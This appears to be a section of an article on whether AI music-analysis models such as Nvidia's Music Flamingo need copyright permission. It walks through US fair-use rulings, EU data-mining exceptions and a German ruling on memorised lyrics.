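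### Does analysis need less permission than generation?

The best argument for a lighter rule is that a description doesn't replace a song, so people don't cancel streaming subscriptions because of it. Copyright also doesn't protect facts such as tempo and key. In *Feist* (1991), the case behind Jamendo's compilation claim, the US Supreme Court held that copyright protects only an original selection or arrangement of facts.

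US courts have given search tools considerable freedom to use copyrighted work. In 2015, an appeals court ruled that Google could scan millions of books to make them searchable, because showing short snippets didn't replace the books. A music search engine could make much the same argument, but it wouldn't be protected merely because it doesn't generate content. In February 2025, a federal judge in Delaware rejected a fair-use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to train a competing search tool that did not generate text. Ross appealed the ruling.

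How a company obtained its training material can also matter. In June 2025, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Two days later, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta, mainly because the authors who sued had brought too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. These rulings don't bind the judge in Jamendo's case, but they suggest that Nvidia's position on MF-Skills depends partly on where the songs came from, which Nvidia doesn't disclose in its documents.

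European Union law lets universities and similar bodies copy works they can lawfully access for data analysis in scientific research. Companies may also copy such works for data analysis, unless the owner has reserved the rights in an appropriate way, such as a machine-readable notice online. There is no exception for models that output only text, so a label that has opted out can object to the copying even if the result is just a list of keys and tempos. UMG could still give Nvidia permission to use the recordings it controls, so a contract is the simplest solution in Europe.

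The argument for a lighter rule is weakest for lyrics. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled for the German collecting society GEMA in its case against OpenAI. It found that the company's models had memorised song lyrics and that the exception for data analysis didn't cover this. Music Flamingo was trained to transcribe lyrics, and a complete transcript competes with a licensed lyrics site. A service could reduce the risk by describing a song's themes without quoting its lyrics.

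Music analysis can also contribute to music generation when researchers use Music Flamingo's captions to train music generators. If UMG allowed the model to analyze its catalog on the understanding that the output was only text, UMG would need a separate clause on who may train on that text.
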